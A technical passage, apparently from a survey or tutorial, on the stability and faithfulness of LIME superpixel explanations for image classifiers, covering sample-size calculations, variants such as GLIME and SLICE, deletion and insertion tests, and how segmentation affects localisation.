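If all masks have equal weight, a region's score is roughly the average output over the images that show it minus the average over those that hide it. With n masks, each average covers about n/2 images. Let σ be the typical size of the surrogate's error on one image, which is the part of the output that the region scores don't account for. Each average then has a variance of σ²/(n/2), or 2σ²/n. The variance of the difference is 4σ²/n, so the standard error of the score is

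2σ/√n

With σ = 0.2 and n = 1,000 masks, the standard error of a score is about 0.013, and that of the difference between two scores is about 0.018. If two regions have long-run scores of 0.11 and 0.10, they will come out in the wrong order in nearly 30% of runs. With about 12,800 masks, the difference of 0.01 would be twice its standard error.

The classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so the scores vary between runs only because LIME draws different masks. If the surrogate matched the classifier exactly, σ would be zero, and every run with enough masks would give the same scores, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty. In the example of the dog's head and body, the surrogate was off by 0.05 on each image, which gives a standard error of 0.003 with 1,000 masks. Stable scores are therefore easier to get when the classifier's response is close to additive.

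The formula is accurate only when n is much larger than d, the number of regions. For smaller samples, a better approximation replaces n with n − d − 1, the number of masks minus the number of unknowns in the surrogate. With 49 regions and σ = 0.2, the standard error is about 0.021 for 400 masks and 0.057 for 100.

With 50 masks, as in one of Pihlgren and Främling's tests, there are no masks beyond those needed to fit the scores, so every departure from additivity in the classifier's output ends up in the scores. LIME's ridge penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit, but it doesn't make up for the information that more masks would provide.

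### A convergence proof with an impractical bound

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's scores approach the limit explanation for any classifier whose output stays within some bound M. Leaving out the ridge penalty, they showed that the list of scores is within a distance ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if n is at least of the order of

max(M, M²) × ε⁻² × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η)

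Here ν is the kernel width. At LIME's default of 0.25, the exponential is e^64, or about 6 × 10²⁷. With 60 regions, d⁷ is about 3 × 10¹². For an error of 0.1 and outputs between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds 10⁴² masks, but 60 regions allow only about 10¹⁸ different masks.

This sample size is sufficient but far from necessary, because the proof has to cover every bounded classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. In their experiments with simple shape detectors, runs of 1,000 masks gave scores close to the predicted limits. The theorem shows that the scores converge, but the standard error is a better guide to how many masks to draw.

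### Finer segmentations need more masks

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how many queries any method would need to identify the regions that matter, however it chose its masks and analysed the outputs. If k of d regions matter, there are C(d, k) possible sets, and identifying the right one takes log₂ C(d, k) bits of information. For 5 regions out of 50, that is about 21 bits. Splitting each region into four gives 20 out of 200, which takes about 90 bits.

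Each query conveys a limited amount of information. Karakaya and Ercetin proved that if the task requires more bits per query than that limit, the probability of a mistake approaches 1 as the problem grows. For example, if a query conveyed at most 0.1 bits, reliable identification would take at least about 210 queries for the coarse segmentation and 900 for the fine one.

The analysis treats the surrogate's errors as random noise, which may make the limit too pessimistic for a real classifier. It also counts an explanation as wrong if a single region is missing, although most users could tolerate that. In the experiments, regressions like those in LIME and KernelSHAP still failed at some sample sizes where an ideal method would have succeeded.

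### GLIME

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the tiny weights in their version of the kernel, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. Their method, GLIME, builds the weighting into its sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, hides each region with a probability that depends on the kernel width and gives every mask equal weight. Another, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise instead of hiding regions, so it needs no fill.

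One test of the methods used 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten seeds for each. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. Removing the weights made LIME more stable, while removing the penalty helped only a little. However, the test used straight-line distance instead of the software's default cosine distance, so it didn't measure LIME as most people use it.

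The table gives their Jaccard indices for GLIME. The second column follows from their formula.

| Kernel width | Chance that GLIME-Binomial hides a region | GLIME-Binomial, 128 masks | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 masks | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

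The near-perfect index at a width of 0.25 may be weak evidence that the scores are repeatable. If the program followed the formula, over 99% of runs with 1,024 masks and 60 regions would never hide a region, and the agreement would depend on how the program breaks ties. The results at a width of 5 are more useful for judging ordinary LIME, which also hides about half the regions and weights most masks fairly evenly. An index of 0.661 means two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions.

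Tan and colleagues also proved that GLIME-Binomial has a much smaller sufficient sample size than LIME. Their bound for LIME contains a factor of 2^(8d) that the one for GLIME-Binomial lacks. But neither bound gives the minimum number of masks a method needs, so the comparison doesn't prove that LIME is exponentially slower.

### Stratified sampling

Rashid and colleagues changed how many regions each mask hides. For each mask, their program picks a number q between 0 and 1 at random and shows each region with probability q, so every number of visible regions, from none to all, is equally likely. To correct for drawing so many masks that show very few or very many regions, the program multiplies the weight of a mask with i of the d regions visible by (d + 1) × C(d, i)/2^d.

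Rashid and colleagues compared this with ordinary LIME on 150 ImageNet photographs, using 50 to 200 superpixels and ten runs of 1,000 masks. The outputs covered more of the range between zero and the original output, the region scores differed more from one another, and R² was higher on average. For the hyena, the averaged scores highlighted about the same spot with all four segmentations. They did not report how well individual runs agreed.

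The correction reduces the effective sample size because it leaves many masks with almost no weight. With 60 regions, it multiplies the weight of a mask that shows 30 of them by 6.3 and the weight of a mask that shows 45 by 0.003. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about 225 for 1,000 masks, ignoring the kernel. With 200 regions it is about 125, which is less than the surrogate's 201 unknowns, so some of the higher R² and the larger differences between scores may come from fitting noise.

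### SLICE

SLICE replaces each hidden region with a blurred copy and chooses the blur strength for each image and classifier so that the surrogate fits as well as possible. To find unstable regions, it then resamples the masks and outputs 10,000 times and refits the surrogate each time. If a region's score changes sign across these refits, SLICE stops hiding that region and repeats the process with the others.

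Bora and colleagues tested SLICE with two networks and 50 images from each of two data sets, running each method 20 times per image. Their consistency measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the agreement between rankings multiplied by one minus the average sign entropy. They set the ranking agreement to favour the top ranks so strongly that the first region alone has about 89% of the weight.

The supplement to *SLICE* (2024) gives the median improvements for the four combinations of network and data set:

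| Comparison | Median gain in consistency |
|---|---|
| SLICE over LIME | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| SLICE over BayLIME | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| SLICE over its blur alone | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| SLICE over its region filter alone | 0.51 to 0.56 |

Most of SLICE's gain in repeatability comes from the blur. The LIME baseline filled hidden regions with black, whereas SLICE's blur mixes each pixel only with others in a 5 by 5 window. A neural network's response to such a small change is usually close to linear, so the linear surrogate's errors shrink faster than its scores. Choosing the blur by how well the surrogate fits probably favours weak blurs for the same reason. SLICE's scores are stable, but they show how the classifier responds to a slight loss of detail, which may differ from its response to losing the whole region.

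SLICE is also slower, taking 89 seconds per image on Inception v3 against LIME's 19. Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* that SLICE is more consistent than LIME, but disputed the claim that its explanations are also more faithful to the classifier. LIME's regions often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects than SLICE's did, although that doesn't prove the classifier used them. They also proposed GRID-LIME, which replaces superpixels with a grid, and found that it improved stability without losing efficiency.

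### S-LIME and BayLIME

*S-LIME* (2021) keeps drawing samples until a statistical test indicates that the selected features are stable. The motivating experiment used a random forest and tabular breast cancer data. In 100 LIME runs of 1,000 samples each, only three features appeared consistently in the top five. With such a test, the user doesn't have to guess n, but the test can require many samples when two features have nearly equal scores.

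BayLIME combines the scores from new masks with prior knowledge about which regions matter. Bora and colleagues used it with a prior from Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from a network's internal layers, so this version needs access to those layers. Because the same prior pulls the scores toward it in every run, they agree more closely from run to run, even if the prior is wrong.

### Stable scores can be wrong

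Lindl and colleagues ran three methods ten times on each of 100 images and measured agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all runs rank the regions identically and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, their inpainting method LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. Although LIME was the most repeatable, it did not rank the sticking plaster first in their example, but LILI did.

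More masks can't correct an error that the fill causes, such as the near-zero score of a uniform region under mean fill.

### Choosing the number of masks

A user can find a suitable n for a particular image and classifier as follows:

1. Fix the segmentation, fill and kernel. Run LIME once with 1,000 masks, or more if there are hundreds of regions, and estimate σ from the surrogate's errors. For a standard error of s, n should be about (2σ/s)². With σ = 0.2 and s = 0.005, that is 6,400 masks.
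2. Run LIME with that n and five to ten new seeds. Compare the top regions and calculate the standard deviation of each score.
3. If the top regions change, double n and try again. If two regions keep trading places because their scores are almost equal, present them as tied.
4. Fit the surrogate once more to the masks from all the final runs. With ten runs, this reduces the standard error to about a third of its value for one run.
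5. Repeat the procedure with another segmentation and another fill. Report these differences separately from the spread between seeds, along with n and the number of runs.

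## Testing whether the marked regions drive the prediction

Scores that are the same in every run can still rank the regions wrongly. Checking the ranking requires removing the high-scoring regions and seeing how the classifier's output changes. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what the classifier uses.

### Hiding regions in order of score

The two most common tests, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE*. Deletion starts with the original image and hides its parts one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, recording the classifier's output for the class after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of this output against the share of the image hidden. If the top-ranked parts matter, the output falls early and the area is small. Insertion starts with a fully hidden image and restores the parts in the same order, so a good explanation gives a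 large area.

Deletion can also start with the lowest-scoring parts, in which case the output should stay high for a long time. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two orders in the symmetric relevance gain, which is the area under the output curve when the least important parts are hidden first, minus the area when the most important are hidden first. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a reversed ranking scores below zero.

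In the dog example, the scores were 0.6 for the head, 0.3 for the body and 0 for the background. Hiding one region at a time gives three equal steps:

| Order of hiding | Start | One hidden | Two hidden | All hidden | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, background | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.267 |
| Background, body, head | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.667 |

Each step adds the average of the outputs at its two ends, multiplied by its width of 1/3. The first area is (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05)/3 = 0.267 and the second is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.30)/3 = 0.667, so the gain is 0.667 − 0.267 = 0.40. An explanation that ranked the body above the head would have areas of 0.367 and 0.567, and a gain of 0.20.

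Insertion produces the same images as least-important-first hiding, in reverse order, so its area here is also 0.667. This holds only if both tests use the same fill, but *RISE* uses a different fill for each. It inserts regions into a blurred copy of the image, because an oval piece on a plain canvas could look like a balloon. For deletion, it uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred patch.

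Papers use different conventions for these areas. Pihlgren and Främling average the classifier's outputs for ten images, ranging from nothing hidden to everything hidden. A plain average of the four outputs in the dog example would give a gain of 0.30 instead of 0.40. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) measures the area over 128 levels and stops when 90% of the pixels are hidden. It also calls the area a "deletion score" when the least relevant pixels are hidden first, so a higher score is better, unlike in *RISE*.

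Region size also affects the gain if the curve's horizontal axis counts pixels instead of regions. If the head covers 5% of the picture, the body 15% and the background 80%, the same three scores give a gain of about 0.80, simply because the irrelevant background is large.

These tests detect errors in the order of the regions, but not in the size of their scores. Scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 would produce the same curves as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

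### Showing only the marked regions

A preservation check hides everything except the marked regions and records whether the classifier still gives the same answer. A deletion check hides only the marked regions and records whether the answer changes. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, ran both checks on the EfficientNetB4 network using 100 photographs, with at most three marked regions per image.

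For LIME with SLIC superpixels, the network's prediction stayed the same in 74 images when only the marked regions were shown, but changed in only 39 when those regions were hidden. In at least 35 images, therefore, the network made the same prediction with the marked regions alone and without them. The evidence in those images was redundant, so an unchanged prediction after hiding the marked regions doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong.

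The preservation test detects an explanation that leaves out something the classifier needs. It can't detect one that marks too much, since an explanation that marks the whole image always passes. The result therefore needs to include the share of the image that stayed visible.

The test result also depends on the fill, as Sokol and Flach's husky photograph showed. Knab and colleagues ran a related check in which they replaced the less relevant superpixels with a background. With SLIC, the prediction then stayed the same in 36 images instead of 74. They acknowledge that the replacement value can bias such checks and suggest generated content as a more neutral fill.

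### R² and random weights

A low R² means that the surrogate doesn't describe the classifier's responses well, for instance because many regions interact, and there is then little point in testing the ranking further. A high R² only means that the surrogate fits the responses to the masked images. An important region of uniform color can still score near zero if masking replaces it with its mean color, because the replacement barely changes the image.

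*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reports conflicting results across measures for scanned documents. LIME had a higher R² with quickshift than with SLIC (0.389 against 0.218) and a slightly better deletion score (0.073 against 0.089), but a much worse insertion score (0.080 against 0.374). The difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.007 for quickshift and 0.285 for SLIC. If both tests used the same fill, quickshift's ranking was hardly better than a random one. LIME's masks in this study were black, and black patches may have lowered the output wherever they fell.

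The model-randomisation check replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it reflects the image rather than the classifier. An edge detector would fail this check, although its maps can look convincing. Knab and colleagues report that explanations passed for 66 to 74 of their 100 images, with little difference between segmentations.

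Superpixel borders come from the image, so they stay the same when the classifier's weights change. The maps from before and after the change can therefore look similar even if their scores differ, and it is better to compare the scores. A change in the scores is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can respond to the weights and still rank the regions badly.

The check also requires access to the classifier's weights. Without that access, one can shuffle the recorded outputs among the masks and refit the surrogate. Any original score that isn't clearly larger than the scores from the shuffled data could be noise.

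### Evidence in a known place

For most photographs, nobody knows the correct explanation of the classifier's prediction. Experimenters can instead plant a feature for the classifier to use, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow, but they also have to confirm with further images that the classifier relies on it. If the classifier ignores the feature, an explanation that leaves it unmarked is correct.

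*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial images of birds from which single parts, such as a beak or a wing, can be removed. The change in the classifier's output when a part is removed gives a reference for that part's importance. Because the images are synthetic, a part can be removed without covering it with a grey patch.

Real data sometimes contain a known shortcut. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, many pages carry identification codes associated with one class, and classifiers lose accuracy when someone covers the codes. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages when the regions were boxes around pieces of text. With SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

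This suggests that the superpixels hid the shortcut, perhaps because they merged the small code with the paper around it. However, the study chose the 15 pages using one of the explanations it was comparing. Covering the code on each page and measuring how much the output fell would have given an independent reference.

Tests with known evidence can reveal that an explanation misses the real cause more directly than any test without a reference. But planted marks tend to be small, distinct and in one place, so a method that finds them may still miss evidence that is spread out, like the texture of fur.

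### When the test resembles the explanation

The main weakness of deletion, insertion and preservation is that they hide regions much as LIME does. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that such faithfulness measures can themselves count as explanation methods. If LIME and the test use the same regions and the same fill, a good result mainly confirms that LIME predicted the effects of the kind of perturbation it was fitted to.

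Blücher and colleagues measured how much it helps to compute an explanation with the same fill used to test it. They computed Shapley values for 25 superpixels per image using several fills, then tested each set of values with simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours into the gap. Shapley values computed with the same inpainting had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for mean colour, the worst mismatch. Across four test fills, the matching explanation scored highest on three and was nearly level with the best on the fourth.

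Even the mismatched Shapley values beat the best alternative, which traces contributions back through the network and scored 0.35, so the choice of fill doesn't fully determine the ranking. But if a new method beats an old one by 0.05, a better match with the test could account for the whole difference.

Pihlgren and Främling's comparison of scoring formulas uses similar fills in the explanations, which hide regions with the average colour of ImageNet, and in the test, which uses the average colour of the image. All the formulas benefit alike from this similarity, so the comparison is still fair, but the gains might be smaller with a different kind of fill.

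A test that hides the same superpixels the explanation used can miss a fault in the segmentation. Suppose one superpixel contains a husky's ear and some snow, and only the ear affects the output. Hiding the whole superpixel lowers the output, so the explanation appears correct even though it also marks the snow. To avoid this, one can give each pixel its superpixel's score and then hide squares of a grid in order of their average score.

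### Rankings that change with the fill

Missingness bias affects these tests too. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran the most-important-first test on several explanation methods, filling in the removed pixels with either zeros or random noise. It attributes the drop in the classifier's output partly to the lost information and partly to the strangeness of the altered images.

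Blücher and colleagues tested how far this affects comparisons between methods. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 set-ups, combining four numbers of superpixels (25 to 5,000), five fills and two versions of ResNet-50. The fills ranged from the data set's mean colour to content generated by a diffusion model. In each set-up, they ranked the same pixel-scoring explanation methods and a random ranking.

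Hiding the most important parts first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and hiding the least important parts first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients ranked first or last depending on what replaced the hidden parts and the order of hiding. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a set-up in which it ranks first.

The random ranking explains much of the disagreement. Let R be the average area when regions are hidden in random order. If the fill disrupts the classifier quickly, R is low, and hiding the most important regions first can lower the area by at most R. If the fill disrupts it only slowly, R is high, and hiding the least important regions first can raise the area by at most 1 − R. Each order can distinguish good methods from bad ones only when its limit leaves enough room for their scores to differ.

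The choice of classifier also affects this test. One of the two ResNet-50 networks was trained with a newer procedure, and it recognised images confidently even when flat patches covered much of them.

The symmetric relevance gain removes R from the comparison. With A for an area,

(A_least first − R) + (R − A_most first) = A_least first − A_most first

In the dog example, the average area over all six orders is 0.456. The least-first order improves on this average by 0.211 and the most-first order by 0.189, for a total of 0.40. With this combined measure, the 40 set-ups gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of one method's result across the set-ups was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate orders, but 0.0005 for the combined measure.

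Rankings can be consistent and still wrong, since all 40 set-ups replace parts of photographs and may share errors. Some researchers therefore use the gain or both orders, and also vary the fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* tests its explanations with the mean colour and with the noisy blended fill of Rong and colleagues, which had made the two orders agree more closely. None of these tests is reliable if someone has built the classifier to behave differently on masked images.

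### Agreement with the classifier and agreement with people

Another common way to judge an explanation is to compare it with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, an explanation counts as a hit if its highest-scoring point lies inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area that the box and the marked region share by the area they cover together.

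Such tests measure whether the explanation found the object, which may not be what the classifier used. *RISE* gives the example of a network that recognises a car by the road under it:

| | Explanation marks the car | Explanation marks the road |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the car | faithful, passes the box test | unfaithful, fails the box test |
| Classifier uses the road | unfaithful, passes the box test | faithful, fails the box test |

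The bottom row is the relevant one for finding shortcuts. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the error in the lower left cell as confirmation bias, in which people see the object marked and conclude that the network used it. Box tests are useful when other evidence, such as a planted feature, already shows that the classifier depends on the object.

An explanation that is faithful to the classifier can mark a region that carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose a classifier decides whether a small warning lamp is lit by subtracting the brightness of the wall from the brightness of the lamp. The wall's brightness is unrelated to whether the lamp is lit, but hiding the wall changes the output, so a faithful explanation marks it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* proves for a linear model that feature-hiding methods assign importance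 to this kind of input.

### Do good test results mean useful explanations?

An explanation can be faithful without helping anyone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one type of explanation. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the images in the test pool, and half of those misclassified images had been altered to fool it.

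| Shown with the label and confidence | Users' accuracy, ImageNet | Users' accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map from Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the most important pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most striking object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

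On ImageNet, maps of the classifier's evidence did not help statistically significantly more than a map that ignored the classifier. Grad-CAM had passed a model-randomisation check in earlier work. Heat maps were more helpful for unaltered images weighted by how often they occur in ImageNet, where accuracy was 88.8% with a heat map and 84.8% with the classifier's confidence alone.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores predicted how well people did. The highest correlation was 0.22, for intersection over union with Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Correlations for the other method and for the dog photographs were between −0.12 and 0.07. All three scores compare heat maps with human-drawn boxes, so the study provides no direct evidence about deletion or insertion. It also didn't include LIME.

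In a newer study by Knab and colleagues, 87 people rated LIME explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5 and clearly preferred regions that followed whole objects. Such ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks, so a correct explanation that marked the road would probably get low ratings. The later husky-and-wolf experiment comes closer to measuring usefulness, because its participants had to predict the classifier's answers.

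### A minimum set of checks

For a single explanation, the following checks cost little compared with LIME's own queries, apart from the second segmentation, which needs a new LIME run:

1. Calculate R² on masks that the surrogate has not seen. If it is low, don't interpret the ranking.
2. Hide the regions in both orders and report both areas and their difference. Do the same for about 20 random orders. With ten steps per order, this takes roughly 200 queries.
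3. Show the marked regions alone, then hide only those regions. Report the classifier's answer each time and the share of the image that is marked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a second fill of a different kind. If LIME used mean colour, for example, use blended colours or an inpainter.
5. Make a second explanation with another segmentation and compare the two pixel by pixel. Test both on a grid that neither of them used.

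Before relying on explanations of a particular classifier, one should also run the model-randomisation check, or shuffle the outputs if the weights are unavailable, and test at least one case where the location of the evidence is known. Agreement between repeated runs belongs in the same report as a separate result.

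## Where superpixel boundaries help or hurt localisation

Localisation is how closely the area marked by an explanation matches the evidence, meaning the pixels that the classifier used. LIME can only mark whole superpixels, so it can't locate evidence more precisely than the segmentation allows. Localisation is worse when a superpixel boundary cuts through the evidence or when one superpixel contains both the evidence and something else.

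### Regions that match the evidence

When a superpixel's boundary follows the edge of an object part, masking that superpixel removes the whole part. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either half of an ear. If a square grid splits the ear down the middle, hiding one square leaves half the ear visible, and the classifier's dog score hardly changes. Hiding a superpixel that covers the whole ear removes both halves, and the score falls.

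Superpixels also reduce the number of scores to estimate. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes reducing thousands of pixels to a few hundred superpixels while preserving important object boundaries. The explanation is also easier to read, because a user learns more from the outline of an ear than from an arbitrary square.

*INSIGHT* (2025) makes a similar case for superpixels in detecting AI-generated images, which can contain small flaws such as faint checkerboard patterns or odd blending at the edges of objects. Fixed square patches may cut a flaw in two or mix its pixels with clean background, whereas superpixels follow object boundaries and keep similar pixels together. This argument gives a reason to expect better localisation but does not measure it.

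*AttributionLab* measures the effect of boundaries. It uses a neural network with every weight set by hand, so the pixels the network uses are known exactly. Each image has patches of several colours on a plain background. The network counts the pixels of each colour and names the most common one, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

The test gives each pixel its region's score and compares the resulting map with the true evidence. Precision is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the coloured patches. Recall measures how fully the scores cover those patches. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). LIME's F1 score was below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher regions, at least 0.5 but below 0.6 with quickshift, and at least 0.6 with regions from Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects.

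Changing the segmentation alone therefore turned a failure into a pass. But these images suit object outlines unusually well, because each piece of evidence is a solid patch of colour with a sharp edge. Because the network counts pixels, cutting a patch in two probably does little harm, so the test mainly penalises regions that include background. Splitting does more damage when a classifier depends on several pieces together.

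### When a border splits the evidence

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the effect of splitting for a shape detector, a very simple classifier of greyscale images. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape S is brighter than a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = Π_{u∈S} 1[x_u > τ]

The bracket equals 1 when pixel u is bright enough and 0 otherwise, so a single dark pixel makes the product zero. With black fill, hiding any region that contains part of the shape therefore makes the detector output zero.

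If one superpixel contains the whole shape, the limit explanation gives it a score of 1 and every other region 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, the detector outputs 1 only when all p are visible, so with a wide kernel each gets a score of about 1/2^(p−1). This score is the difference between the detector's average output when the region is visible and when it is hidden. When the region is visible, the average is 1/2^(p−1), the probability that a random mask also shows the other p − 1 regions. When it is hidden, the output is always 0.

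The scores do not depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If one superpixel contains 99% of the shape and its neighbour contains the other 1%, both score 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 masks, and the scores were close to the predictions.

Real classifiers usually depend less on any single piece. A network that recognises a dog will seldom change its answer because the tip of an ear is missing, so a region containing only that tip would score close to zero. The strict result applies when the classifier needs every piece, as it might when reading a number or a short word.

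The opposite case is a classifier for which any one of the p pieces is enough. When region j is visible, the output is always 1. When it is hidden, the output is 0 only if the mask also hides all the other pieces, which happens with probability 1/2^(p−1). The difference is again 1/2^(p−1). For four pieces, the methods give these scores:

| Method | All four pieces needed | Any one piece is enough |
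|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.125 each | 0.125 each |
| Shapley value | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Hiding one region at a time | 1 each | 0 each |

With 60 regions, LIME's default weights change its two figures only slightly. Neither LIME's scores nor the Shapley values show whether the classifier needs all the pieces or just one. LIME's intercept differs, at about −0.19 when all are needed and 0.69 when one is enough, but the usual displays leave it out. Hiding each region separately distinguishes the two cases. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that redundant evidence can also distort deletion tests. If either of two features is enough, the one removed first appears useless.

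Splitting also reduces the total score that LIME gives the evidence. Shapley values always add up to 1 here, but LIME's scores add up to p/2^(p−1). The surrogate fits worse too, with an R² of p/(2^p − 1) under equal weights. The figures are the same whether the classifier needs every piece or only one:

| Pieces | LIME score of each | LIME total | Shapley value of each | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
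| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.03 |

With many pieces, the ranking of regions also becomes unreliable, which matters more than the small scores. If the classifier needs eight pieces, only about 4 of 1,000 random masks show all of them. An irrelevant region has a 1 in 16 chance of being visible in all four of those masks, and would then score about as high as the real pieces. About three of 50 irrelevant regions would do so. R² falls along with the scores, so a low R² is a useful warning.

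Mean fill can make an explanation mark a superpixel that contains only a sliver of the shape and leave out the one that contains most of it. Suppose the shape has a brightness of 0.9, its surroundings 0.1, and the detector's threshold is 0.5. Most of the shape lies in one superpixel and fills 60% of it, so that superpixel's mean brightness is 0.58. Replacing the superpixel with its mean leaves the shape's pixels above the threshold, so the detector still responds and the superpixel scores 0. The rest of the shape fills 5% of the neighbouring superpixel, whose mean is 0.14. Replacing that superpixel with its mean stops the detector from responding, so it scores 1.

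Splitting does no such harm when the classifier adds up its evidence linearly, because a region's score is then the sum of its pixels' contributions. If a border divides a region with a score of 0.40 into three parts, they might score 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, which still total 0.40. This holds for any fill that doesn't depend on the segmentation, such as black. With mean fill, each new part has its own average colour, so the total can change.

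Even in the linear case, ranking superpixels by score can mislead. If a guitar contributes 0.40 split equally across five superpixels and a sofa contributes 0.10 in one, the sofa ranks first because each piece of the guitar scores only 0.08. A user can correct this by adding up the scores of regions that belong to the same object, but when those regions interact, adding up their LIME scores doesn't recover the contribution lost by splitting the object.

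### When one region merges several things

A superpixel that is too large can combine evidence for a class with evidence against it. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence linearly, and a brown superpixel covers a cat's ear and part of a dog's muzzle. The ear contributes +0.40 to the output for "cat" and the muzzle −0.30. LIME gives the region a score of +0.10, because each mask shows or hides both together.

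That score correctly predicts the effect of removing the whole region. But it combines two strong, opposing effects into a weak one, so an unrelated region with a score of 0.15 would rank higher. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the superpixel would look irrelevant. Sampling more masks can't separate them, but a finer segmentation can, as can a separate test that hides the ear and the muzzle in turn.

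A superpixel that combines relevant and irrelevant pixels can still rank first, but it locates the evidence less precisely. Suppose a classifier relies on a 40-pixel mark inside a superpixel of 1,000 pixels, and the other 960 don't affect the output. The superpixel gets the mark's full score. Its recall is 100% because it contains the whole mark, but its precision is 4% because only 40 of its 1,000 pixels are evidence.

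A viewer might miss such a mark, especially if the rest of the superpixel shows something plausible, such as the animal's face. Reducing the average region to 40 pixels would make the location more precise but would create 25 times as many regions. LIME would then need far more masks, and the borders might cut the mark into pieces.

### Evidence that no region isolates

Evidence such as texture is often spread out, so moving the borders can't isolate it. Suppose an animal's fur covers ten superpixels and a classifier can recognise it from any one of them. Each superpixel then gets a score of 1/2^9, or about 0.002. Only one mask in 1,024 hides all ten, so more than a third of LIME runs with 1,000 masks would never include such a mask. The classifier's output wouldn't change in those runs, even though the fur determines the answer.

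A colour cast over the whole image, like the sepia in the "retro" example, has the same effect because every visible patch shows it. Blur can work this way too. Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of alteration in photographs of birds: blur around the edges, a darker centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels and a small text watermark. They gave each photograph one of two labels at random and altered only the photographs with one of the labels, so a network could predict the labels well only by using the alteration.

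They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall in the area that the alteration could affect. None of the five explanation methods, including LIME with its default quickshift regions, achieved this consistently. The best method, a gradient-based version of SHAP that uses no superpixels, placed an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered area when that area covered 40% of the picture on average.

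For LIME, sampling noise can lower the score on this test just as poor localisation can, because the test adds up absolute scores. If 50 irrelevant regions had true scores of zero and standard errors of 0.01, their absolute scores would average about 0.008 and add up to about 0.4. If the planted evidence scored 0.5 in total and all regions were the same size, it would receive only 56% of the attribution, even with perfect borders.

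Zhou and colleagues also found that explanations often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can classify an image based on a missing watermark, but LIME only hides parts of the image. It can't add the watermark to test whether the output changes, so no region of the image shows the reason for the classification.

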